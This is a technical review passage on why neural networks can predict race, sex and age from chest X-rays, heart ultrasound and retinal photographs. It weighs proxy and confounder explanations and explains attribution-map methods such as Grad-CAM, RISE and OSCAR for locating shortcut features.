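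Such a test measures what information is left in the altered images only if the network is retrained on them. Otherwise, it measures what one particular network can do with them. When the researchers blurred only the test images, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.72, although networks trained on blurred images did much better. The strength of the blur may explain some of this difference, but a network trained only on sharp X-rays can also fail on blurred ones because they look unfamiliar.

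### What it takes to rule out a proxy

The abstract of the 2022 paper states that race detection "is not due to proxies". In the discussion, Gichoya and colleagues write more cautiously that they could not identify any feature that explained the result, and that a combination of features could be partly responsible. The experiments support the cautious claim, but the claim in the abstract depends on assumptions that the study could not check.

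It assumes, for instance, that the recorded proxies contain as much information as the visible ones. BMI is a single number, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are. A label records that a patient has an enlarged heart, but not how large it is, and the labels are noisy. A network might therefore learn considerably more from the body build or disease visible in an image than a model could learn from BMIs and labels.

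The stronger version also assumes that weak clues stay weak when a network combines them. But many weak clues can add up to a strong one, as in the earlier example of a majority vote. For clues on a continuous scale, there is a simple formula. If n clues are independent, follow normal distributions with the same spread in both groups, and each have an AUROC of A, then the best combination of them has

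AUROC = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.61, the score of the disease labels, it takes about 45 clues to reach 0.97. With A = 0.65, the score of all the recorded features together, it takes about 24. Real clues overlap, so the number would be higher. This is a reason to doubt that the few proxies on the list could explain the result, and also a reason not to conclude that the signal is something other than proxies. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and there is room in it for many weak clues.

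Finally, the list of candidates has to be complete. Gichoya and colleagues tested acquisition as a candidate and found that networks trained on images from one machine or one hospital could still predict race. They add that Boston and Stanford imaged all patients in the same places and with the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That is doubtful, because staff choose between a bedside and a standing X-ray according to how ill the patient is, and illness differs by race in both collections. Two patients at the same hospital can therefore have quite different images for reasons that correlate with race but have nothing to do with anatomy.

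Stratification has a similar limit. A network that works equally well in every BMI group doesn't depend on BMI alone, but it could still use the view, the exposure and the size of the heart within each group.

### Heart ultrasound and skewed training data

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) reached a very different conclusion about race in a heart ultrasound study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained networks on short ultrasound videos from 99,909 Stanford patients, one video per patient, and tested them at Stanford and at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

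| Attribute | Stanford (new patients) | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, AUROC | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Age, average error | 7.4 years | about 9 years |
| Black, AUROC | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian, AUROC | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Age and sex were fairly easy to predict, but race was not. The paper also concluded that race prediction did not transfer well between hospitals. This is less clear from the numbers, because the AUROC for sex fell as much as the AUROC for White patients, and more than the AUROCs for the other two groups.

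The weak scores may also partly reflect the amount of training data. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same type of video, from about 28,000 patients, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.60. The Stanford network did better on Cedars-Sinai patients without having trained on any, so the videos must contain more information than the local networks were using. When Duffy and colleagues combined networks for four views of the heart, the local scores rose to between 0.60 and 0.72.

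The main experiment tested whether a network could predict race through another attribute. The researchers built training sets in which race and sex were correlated to a chosen degree. At a bias of 50%, half of the White patients and half of the non-White patients were men. At 80%, men made up 80% of the White patients and 20% of the non-White patients. At 100%, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. They did the same with age, split at 65.

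As the bias made sex or age a stronger clue to race, the AUROC for race rose from near chance to about 0.85, roughly the same as for sex or age. Making race a clue to sex or age instead hardly changed the scores for those attributes. A network that recognises sex easily but race only with difficulty uses sex to predict race but doesn't rely on race to recognise sex.

This result shows that a confounder can produce an impressive score for race. The score must have risen because the test videos had the same skew as the training videos, since predicting sex doesn't help predict race when the sexes are balanced. But the result doesn't show that sex produced the score in the original data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients were men, compared with 54.1% of Black patients, and balancing the sexes lowered the AUROC for White patients only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57.

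Illness is a better candidate. In the Cedars-Sinai records, heart failure appeared in 53% of Black patients' entries and chronic kidney disease in 41%, compared with 43% and 25% for White patients. A simple model given only a list of such diagnoses separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.59 of the network trained on the videos. Many of these conditions change how the heart looks, so a network could learn them from the image, but the similar scores don't prove that it did. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove every confounder and that their results may not apply to other kinds of image.

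In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on chest X-rays, but skewed the test set instead of the training set. They trained a network on CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC for race fell from about 0.93 when all the White test patients were men and all the non-White patients were women to about 0.87 when the sexes were reversed. A similar change with age, divided at 40, reduced it to about 0.85. A network that predicted sex kept an AUROC of about 0.99 regardless of the racial mix.

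Sex and age influence race prediction on chest X-rays, but the results don't support the paper's suggestion that confounders may be the primary route. If the network had mainly recognised sex, reversing the relationship between sex and race would have turned most of its correct answers into wrong ones and pushed the AUROC below 0.5. The reversal lowered the AUROC by only 0.06, so most of the signal must come from elsewhere.

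### Counting grey levels

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all the anatomy from the image. They took 298,827 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three other academic centres, in Indiana, Georgia and Minnesota. Each pixel has a grey level from 0 (black) to 255 (white). For each image, the researchers counted the pixels at every level except 0 and converted the counts to percentages. Shuffling the pixels would not change the resulting list of 255 numbers.

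The best model, a combination of many decision trees, separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in the average brightness of different tissues (AUROC 0.50), so the full distribution of grey levels seems to contain information that averaging removes.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much grey levels reveal about race. The same type of model scored 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other three centres together, and reached 0.77 only when the researchers pooled all four. Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images in the study and 40% of the rest. Grey levels could easily reveal which collection an image comes from, and a model could then use the source to improve its guess about race. Burns and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. The best score within a single centre was 0.74,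 for distinguishing Black from White patients in Minnesota.

On average, Black patients' images had more dark pixels, at levels that correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, and fewer bright ones, at levels typical of bone and some organs. Possible causes include body build, exposure and the voltage of the X-ray tube, which affects how easily the beam passes through tissue. The researchers therefore repeated the test on images from one model of machine. On these images, a neural network given only the grey levels distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.74 with the voltage fixed, 0.66 with the exposure restricted to a narrow range and 0.62 with both controls.

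These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers trained and evaluated each network only once, and in one controlled test the AUROC for Black patients against everyone else was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A final test, which used only male inpatients aged 60 to 80 and also controlled voltage and exposure, gave an AUROC of 0.69, so the signal in the grey levels did not disappear. The researchers warn that body build still influences the counts even after they discard the image's structure.

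They also trained ordinary networks on the full images under the same controls for voltage and exposure, and the AUROC was 0.99 in every case. This result is more informative than the one in the paper's title. The X-rays came from the Carestream DRX-Revolution, a mobile unit, so most were probably taken at the bedside and the view probably varied little. Differences in machine, voltage and exposure can't be the whole explanation if a network does this well without them.

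### View and other acquisition parameters

Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) makes the strongest case that the way an image is taken matters, linking acquisition factors to race prediction and reporting that reducing their effect also reduced underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, interprets Lotter's result to mean that acquisition makes patients of some races look less abnormal, so that a model overlooks their disease.

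A hypothetical example shows how the view could cause such a gap and how treating the views separately could reduce it. Suppose a model detects disease in 90% of sick patients with bedside X-rays but only 70% of those with standing ones. This could happen if bedside patients in the training data were sicker and the model learned to give their images higher scores. Yayan found higher odds of several abnormal labels in bedside X-rays, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Suppose also that 80% of the sick patients in group 1 have a bedside X-ray, but only 40% of those in group 2 do.

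With one threshold for everyone, the model detects 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the sick patients in group 1 and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78% of those in group 2. The gap is 8 percentage points, even though the model treats patients with the same view the same way. If the hospital lowers the threshold for standing X-rays until the model detects 90% of sick patients there too, the rate becomes 90% in both groups. The hospital can do this without knowing any patient's race. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms among patients who can stand.

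In this example, the view would predict the group fairly poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.70 among the sick patients. A proxy can therefore cause a gap in diagnosis without explaining most of a network's ability to recognise race. Conversely, a feature that reveals race almost perfectly might have no connection to the disease, and correcting for it would then change nothing.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that a network gave a lower probability that the patient was Black when the collarbones appeared higher relative to the top of the lungs. The paper's expert panel suggested that this reflected the mix of bedside and standing X-rays, since the collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside images.

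*RadDiff* goes further and concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. The researchers trained a network to separate White from Asian patients, selected images for which it was more than 95% confident, and compared the two sets. This can reveal differences that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't show which differences the network used to predict race.

### How far the findings conflict

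The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Nobody has overturned the finding that networks can predict race from chest X-rays. Burns and colleagues reproduced it with an AUROC of 0.99, and Bachina and colleagues with about 0.9. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66, but they used X-rays from 1,296 patients and a network trained mostly on other collections. The weak results for heart ultrasound come from videos of a different organ, seen through a narrow window at 112 by 112 pixels. Race was also harder to predict from chest X-rays below 160 by 160 pixels.

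The two accounts of the source, "not due to proxies" and "primarily mediated by confounders", can't both be right, and the evidence for chest X-rays doesn't establish either. Sex, age, illness, body build and image acquisition all seem to contribute, but none has come close to explaining an AUROC of 0.97 when researchers tested it alone or held it constant. The rest could come from many weak proxies, or from a strong one that nobody has measured, such as the shape of the chest or the way software adjusts the contrast.

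An experiment that controlled for only one or two of these features at a time could not show which are responsible. It would be better to match patients on view, machine settings, image processing, body shape and severity of disease together, then train a new network on the matched images. If the score fell to near 0.5, and fell much further than it did with a random sample of the same size, the matched features would account for most of the signal. A score that stayed near 0.97 would mean that most of the signal came from something else. Finding enough matched patients would be difficult, and the features responsible might differ from one city to another.

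### Auditing the dataset before training

In all of these studies, someone first had to think of a candidate proxy. In July 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration announced G-AUDIT, a tool that ranks every recorded attribute by the risk that a model will use it as a shortcut (Whitehead, *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI*, 2026). It builds on a method for medical images from *Data AUDIT* (2023), and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

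G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each attribute. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two equally large groups have disease rates of 40% and 10%, the overall rate is 25% and the uncertainty about one patient's diagnosis is 0.81 bits. Knowing the patient's group lowers the average uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the group's utility is 0.09 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

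*Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers split the data into several parts, train a network to predict the attribute using all but one part, apply it to the remaining part, and repeat until every image has a prediction. They then calculate the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

A network could estimate age partly by recognising a disease such as heart failure, which a diagnostic model is supposed to detect. When the disease affects the image, the researchers therefore train separate networks for patients with and without it. Everyone in each group has the same diagnosis, so the network can't use it to predict the attribute.

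Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

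The year and the size of the original image scored highest on both measures, although the researchers had cropped and resized every photograph to the same dimensions. These attributes probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives an example in which a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler next to the lesion. A model can then learn to associate rulers and a certain picture quality with cancer.

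Skin colour had the opposite pattern. A network could detect it to some extent, but it carried no information about the label in this collection, so using it would do little to improve predictions. Neither number measures whether a model would perform equally well on light and dark skin.

The utilities are all small, and it isn't obvious how much harm a utility of 0.05 could do. To estimate this, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained a model each time. They then reversed the relationship between mark and label in the test images. For a mark with about the same utility as the year or image size, the AUROC fell by around 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and real relationships rarely reverse completely.

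The method also works on text. In medical notes that experts had checked for stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. But specialty can be a proxy for sex or race, since the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. A high score on both measures doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because a real sign of disease would also score highly. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgment to clinical experts. Neither measure tests whether an attribute correlates with age, sex or race, so an auditor looking for proxies would have to check that separately. The paper doesn't include chest X-rays, but X-ray view would be an obvious attribute to test there, because it is easy to see in the image and correlates with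 many of the labels.

### From available information to a diagnosis

If a network can predict race with an AUROC of 0.97, the images must contain information about race, but a diagnostic model may not use it. Training on race labels favors any clue to race, including those unrelated to any disease, while training on disease labels favors only clues that improve predictions of disease.

Gichoya and colleagues blur this distinction near the end of their paper, where they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They base this on the performance gaps found in earlier studies and on their own finding that networks can recognise race. Both can be true of a model that doesn't rely on race. In the hypothetical hospital with two views, the gap came from how ill the patients were and how staff had taken their X-rays.

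Some evidence suggests that diagnostic models encode race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and found that its embedding predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.86. That is well below the score of a network trained to predict race, and it does not show whether the layer that makes the diagnosis uses those features.

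## Attribution maps: where the model looks

A probe can show that an embedding contains information about race, but not which part of the X-ray it came from. An *attribution map* scores each region of an image by its importance to a network's prediction, and the scores are usually shown as colours over the image. A map from a network that predicts age or sex may show where a proxy is, and a map from a diagnostic network may show whether the diagnosis depends on the same region.

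A network processes every pixel, so an attribution map doesn't literally show where the model looks, though people often describe it that way. The meaning of a high score depends on how the method calculates it.

### How the methods score a region

*Grad-CAM*, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses a network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces a stack of grids called feature maps. DenseNet-121 has 1,024 feature maps at this stage, and the average of each one is one of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding. Grad-CAM has four steps:

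1. Take the score y for one answer, such as "female", and calculate how much y would change if the value in each cell of each feature map rose slightly. This is the gradient, ∂y/∂A, where A is the value in the cell.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map k to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i, j)).
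4. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image.

In DenseNet-121, the weight α_k is the prediction layer's weight for the k-th number in the embedding, divided by Z. Before step 3 removes the negative totals, the cells therefore add up to the score, apart from a constant, so the map is an exact breakdown of the last step of the calculation but not of the earlier ones. For a 512 by 512 X-ray, the grid has only 16 by 16 cells, and a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside the square it covers.

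*Integrated gradients* scores individual pixels. It compares the image x with a baseline image x′, often a completely black one, and follows the score F as the baseline gradually turns into the image:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here i is a pixel, and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In practice, software averages the gradient over perhaps 50 blends of the two images. The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging over blends helps because the gradient at the final image alone can be misleading. If the model's output rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then levels off, the gradient at full brightness is zero, even though the pixel raised the output.

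The choice of baseline can hide a feature. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input image gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline the method can give too low a score to the dark area that indicates a collapsed lung.

*Occlusion* needs no gradients. It covers one region r at a time and records how much the score falls:

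importance of r = F(x) − F(x with r covered)

The covering square moves across the whole image. *Deep Learning–Guided Retinal Vascular Morphometric Quantification in Cerebral Autosomal Dominant Arteriopathy*, a study of mouse retinas, used squares of 15 by 15 pixels. The network must process the image again for each position, so a 512 by 512 image with 16 by 16 squares takes 1,024 runs. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* lists this computation as a main drawback, and its experiment on lung cancer screening used only 20 scans.

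Occlusion also fails when the same information appears in several places. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if it detects some sign in either shoulder and 0 otherwise. If a patient has the sign in both shoulders, covering only one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each shoulder an importance of zero.

A method called RISE avoids this problem by hiding many regions at once. As *SegClarity* explains, it applies many random masks to the image and adds the masks together, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image. A pixel's value then reflects the average score when that pixel was visible. If the masks hide each region half the time, the average score in the example is 1 when either shoulder is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant region is visible, so both shoulders stand out.

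Attribution methods can produce very different maps for the same network and image. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), Grad-CAM highlighted the fans in a photograph of an ice hockey game, its variant Grad-CAM++ highlighted the player's stick, and RISE highlighted the player. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), no method came first on every measure. Grad-CAM's maps had low resolution, and RISE's tended to be scattered.

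### Age as a stand-in for insurance

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues used Grad-CAM to work out how networks recognise patient attributes. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert and on X-rays of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. In MIMIC-CXR, the networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 1.00 and whether a patient was 60 or older with an AUROC of 0.90.

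The sex network's map for a female patient highlighted breast tissue, as the researchers had expected, but also the shoulder blades, which they had not predicted. The age network's map for an older patient highlighted bones and joints, and the researchers suggested that the network was using bone density.

Another network predicted whether patients had Medicaid, with an AUROC of 0.70. A chest X-ray doesn't directly show a patient's insurance. This network's map also highlighted joints and bone edges, so Jabbour and colleagues inferred that the network was estimating age. Older Americans usually have Medicare, a different public insurance programme, so age is a clue to who has Medicaid.

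They checked the idea by using patients' recorded age, without any image, to predict insurance and two other attributes:

| Attribute | Collection | AUROC from the X-ray | AUROC from age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | MIMIC-CXR | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Married | MIMIC-CXR | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Black | Respiratory failure patients | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Age alone predicts insurance as well as the X-ray does. Age predicts marriage less well than the X-ray does, so the network for marriage probably used something besides age. For race, the 95% confidence interval for the X-ray score runs from 0.54 to 0.79, which is too wide for a useful comparison.

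The check is stronger evidence than the maps, because two networks can both depend on the bones while one uses their density and the other uses signs of arthritis or the width of the chest. But equal AUROCs don't prove that age is the whole explanation, since two predictors can have the same AUROC and be right about different patients. A better test would be whether the insurance network can still pick out Medicaid patients among people of the same age. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean it had relied on age.

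These maps come from networks trained to predict the attribute itself. To test whether a diagnostic network would use the same features, Jabbour and colleagues built training sets in which an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and test sets in which the two were unrelated. When sex matched pneumonia in the training data, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR, versus 0.78 for a network trained without the match. In CheXpert it was 0.63 instead of 0.82. Performance also fell when the matching attribute was age, body-mass index, race, insurance or marital status. It did not fall for pacemakers, but few patients had one.

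A perfect match is an extreme case, so the experiment shows what networks can do but not what they do after ordinary training. The researchers also tried a partial remedy for the heart failure model. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in data without the match, then froze it and trained only a new prediction layer on the skewed heart failure data. When the skew was in age, this raised the AUROC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84 in a test set of only 111 patients. A frozen network can't learn new features for age, although it may already encode some.

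### From a map to a measurement

Researchers can also use a map to form hypotheses. This is useful for retinal photographs, because networks can predict sex from them and ophthalmologists normally can't. Maps from an early network often highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels, but they didn't show how men's discs or vessels differ from women's.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained the VGG16 network to predict sex, using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. On new images, its AUROC was 0.66 for a public collection and 0.73 for a Vancouver hospital. For finer detail, they multiplied each Grad-CAM map by a second map that scores individual pixels. The combined maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to a lesser extent, the fovea (the centre of sharp vision).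 They also used software to alter photographs to strengthen the network's "male" or "female" response. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

The researchers drew 14 measurable hypotheses from these pictures. For example, they tested whether the area around the optic disc is darker in men by measuring the average brightness of a ring around the disc. Cameras differ in their field of view, so where necessary they scaled lengths and areas by the distance between the disc and the fovea.

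They then tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had never processed, and nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction. With 14 tests, a few differences could have appeared by chance, so the researchers tested those nine again on another 400 photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five differences remained significant. Men's retinal vessels had more branches, more nodes (the points that connect branches) and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side. The ring around the optic disc was darker in men.

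The differences are small. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, an earlier version of the study by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) that used a different network, found the same five differences, with sizes of 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow normal distributions, each one alone would predict sex with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.58. Five independent features with differences this size would together reach about 0.65. But the number of branches, the number of nodes and the total length measure much the same thing, so the real figure is probably closer to 0.6. The five features could therefore explain part of what the network learned, but probably not all of it.

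The researchers used the maps to decide what to measure, then found that these features differ between men and women in new photographs. This shows that the features are proxies for sex, but not that the network used them. The researchers never lightened the ring in a man's photograph, for instance, to see whether the network's answer changed.

The features were clear enough to teach. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists shown a man's eye and a woman's eye picked the man's 52% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they did significantly better. The practice included feedback on 50 pairs, so they may also have learned other cues.

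A proxy may be in a different place in diseased eyes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, networks predicted the sex of patients with diabetic eye disease. The maps for women mostly highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, while those for men highlighted the optic disc and the larger vessels. These need not be separate findings about men and women, because Grad-CAM shows only the evidence for the answer the researcher selects and sets the evidence against it to zero. A network could use one feature of the disc as evidence for a man and one feature of the macula as evidence for a woman in every image, and the maps for men would still show only the disc and those for women only the macula.

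### Local and diffuse proxies

Race in chest X-rays is a harder test for these methods, because researchers have not traced the signal to one place. In *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on a network that predicts race. They judged each method by the region it scored highest. If that region matters, the network should be able to predict race from it alone and should make mistakes when it is missing. When the region covered 30% of the image, only RISE met both conditions.

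RISE may have an advantage here because it measures the effect of hiding many regions together. Gichoya and colleagues' patch experiments showed that many parts of an X-ray contain information about race, so RISE's success doesn't mean that the information exists only in that 30%. A map shows what one trained network depends on, and another network could learn to use the rest of the image.

Attribution maps work best for a *local* proxy, which occupies a distinct place in the image. If a network recognises a hospital by the letters in the corner of its X-rays, the map will usually give high scores to that corner, where anyone can see the letters. A map can also provide evidence against such a shortcut. In *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, the highest scores were mostly inside the retina rather than in the black border around it.

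A *diffuse* proxy, such as body build, exposure or contrast, is spread over much of the image. Because each region contributes a little, a map may highlight the whole image faintly or highlight some places for reasons that have little to do with the proxy.

Suppose a network predicts age only from an X-ray's average brightness, because older patients more often had bedside X-rays with a different exposure. Every pixel has the same effect on the average, but integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies that effect by the pixel's brightness, so the brightest pixels, which are mostly bone, get the highest scores. Covering regions with a black square produces the same pattern, since covering a bright region lowers the average most. A researcher who saw either map might conclude that the network used bone density, when it had used only average brightness.

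The example is extreme, but Burns and colleagues' result with grey levels shows that something similar is possible. Their grey-level counts contain no positions, so no particular region of the image holds the information. Konate and colleagues also warn that a network may use such low-level features, and that nobody has a true map of race in an X-ray to check an attribution method against.

A map can also look convincing when the network is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that this can mislead hospital teams that inspect maps before adopting a model.

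### OSCAR: comparing maps from three models

In most of these studies, a person inspected maps one at a time and decided what they had in common. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replaced the inspection with a statistical test called OSCAR. Their reasoning is that if a diagnostic model relies on signs of sex, it should give importance to some of the same regions as a model that predicts sex. OSCAR looks for this similarity in five steps:

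1. Use three models. The *test model* is the diagnostic model under audit. The *baseline model* makes the same diagnosis, but its training data contain the disease equally often in both sexes. The *attribute model* predicts sex and trains on the same balanced images.
2. Make an attribution map from each model for every test image. The main experiments use Grad-CAM.
3. Divide the maps into the same regions, average the scores within each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
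4. For each model, take the median rank of every region over all the test images. This produces one list of ranks per model.
5. Calculate how closely the test model's list matches the attribute model's list after removing what both have in common with the baseline model.

Step 5 is necessary because any two models of the chest will have something in common. They will both tend to ignore the black corners of the image, for instance. If r_TA is the correlation between the lists of the test and attribute models, and r_TB and r_AB are their correlations with the baseline list, the *partial correlation* is

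ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Suppose both lists have a correlation of 0.6 with the baseline list. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them. If r_TA is 0.36, the partial correlation is zero. If r_TA is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.69, so the test and attribute models' lists have more in common than the baseline can explain. The researchers do the equivalent calculation by regression, predicting each list from the baseline list and correlating the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.

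A *permutation test* then checks whether the agreement could be due to chance. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the partial correlation, positive or negative, is at least as strong as the real one. Resampling the test images 10,000 times gives a confidence interval.

The permutation test probably overstates the evidence for the two-dimensional images. ResNet50's feature maps are only 7 by 7 for images of this size, so each attribution map has 49 values before it is enlarged and OSCAR divides it into 64 or more regions. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar ranks, but the test shuffles them as if they were independent.

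Finally, OSCAR calculates each region's contribution to the partial correlation:

region score = z_T × z_A

Here z_T and z_A are the residuals of the test and attribute models for that region, in standard deviations. Adding the scores of all n regions and dividing by n − 1 gives the partial correlation, so the map breaks that correlation down exactly by region.

But a high region score doesn't always mean that the models use that region, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose the base of the lungs, where fluid collects, is very important to the baseline model, but less important to both the test and attribute models than the baseline list would predict. The region would still get a positive score.

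### What OSCAR found

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models that they had deliberately biased. For CheXpert, the disease was pleural effusion and the attribute was sex:

| Training images | Test model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Women with an effusion | 4,975 | 2,500 |
| Women without | 25 | 2,500 |
| Men with an effusion | 25 | 2,500 |
| Men without | 4,975 | 2,500 |

A model could correctly label 99.5% of the training images for effusion from sex alone. On test images without this skew, *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and effusion, was 26% for ResNet50 and 35% for InceptionV3. Random guessing would give about 50%, so both models clearly relied on sex.

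The partial correlations were high, at 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how the researchers divided the image. They also trained a three-dimensional ResNet50 to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using data in which nearly all the patients were men and nearly all the healthy people were women. With the scans divided into 95 anatomical regions, the partial correlation was 0.89.

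The researchers then made the training data less skewed in stages, until 40% of the images broke the pattern. Worst-group accuracy rose, and the partial correlation on CheXpert fell to around zero. Part of this fall results from the study design, because as the training data become balanced, the test model becomes a second copy of the baseline model, and little is left to correlate once the baseline's influence is removed. The plain correlation between the test and attribute models hardly changed on CheXpert.

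Achara and colleagues consider it likely, but not certain, that this happens because the cues to sex are spread across the chest. Breast tissue casts a broad shadow, and the region scores on CheXpert were scattered too. InceptionV3's region scores, however, suggested a more local cue in one corner of the image. The pattern was different in photographs of faces, where a model learned to predict blond hair from data that linked it to women. The biased model's region scores were concentrated on the lower face. With more balanced data, the partial correlation became negative, meaning that the model gave less importance than the baseline to the regions that reveal sex.

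Even an attribution map that highlights a clear location may not distinguish sex differences from disease. In the brain scans, the inner temporal lobe was one of the regions that helped predict sex, but it is also one of the first areas to shrink in Alzheimer's disease. A high score there could reflect a difference between male and female brains, damage from the disease, or both.

### Similar encoding, different reliance

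The same experiment compares encoding with reliance. Achara and colleagues trained linear probes to predict sex from the embeddings of the biased and balanced models:

| Collection and network | Biased model, AUROC for sex | Balanced model, AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, 3D ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

For ResNet50 on CheXpert, the probe did about equally well on both models, although the biased one had a much lower worst-group accuracy. An auditor with only the probe results could not have told which model relied heavily on sex. This supports the distinction between encoding and reliance, but the result depends on the network. For InceptionV3, balancing the training data lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.12, so both encoding and reliance fell.

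The researchers also removed the one direction in the embedding that their probe used to predict sex. This had almost no effect on the models' diagnoses, even though the biased models' errors show that they used sex information. An embedding can contain sex information in many directions, and a prediction layer can use the ones that remain.

### Turning down the suspicious regions

If a map identifies the regions behind a shortcut, it should be possible to reduce their influence without retraining the model. Achara and colleagues tried this with *test-time attenuation*. They calculated a second set of region scores for the agreement between the test and baseline models, and subtracted it from the first. Just before the network averaged its feature maps, they reduced the weight of regions with a positive result, which looked more like signs of sex, and increased the weight of regions with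 a negative result, which looked more like signs of the disease or hair colour. They chose the strength of both changes on three quarters of the test images and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, repeating this for each quarter. As a control, they moved the region scores to random places.

| Images and network | Worst-group accuracy before | After attenuation | With misplaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
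| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

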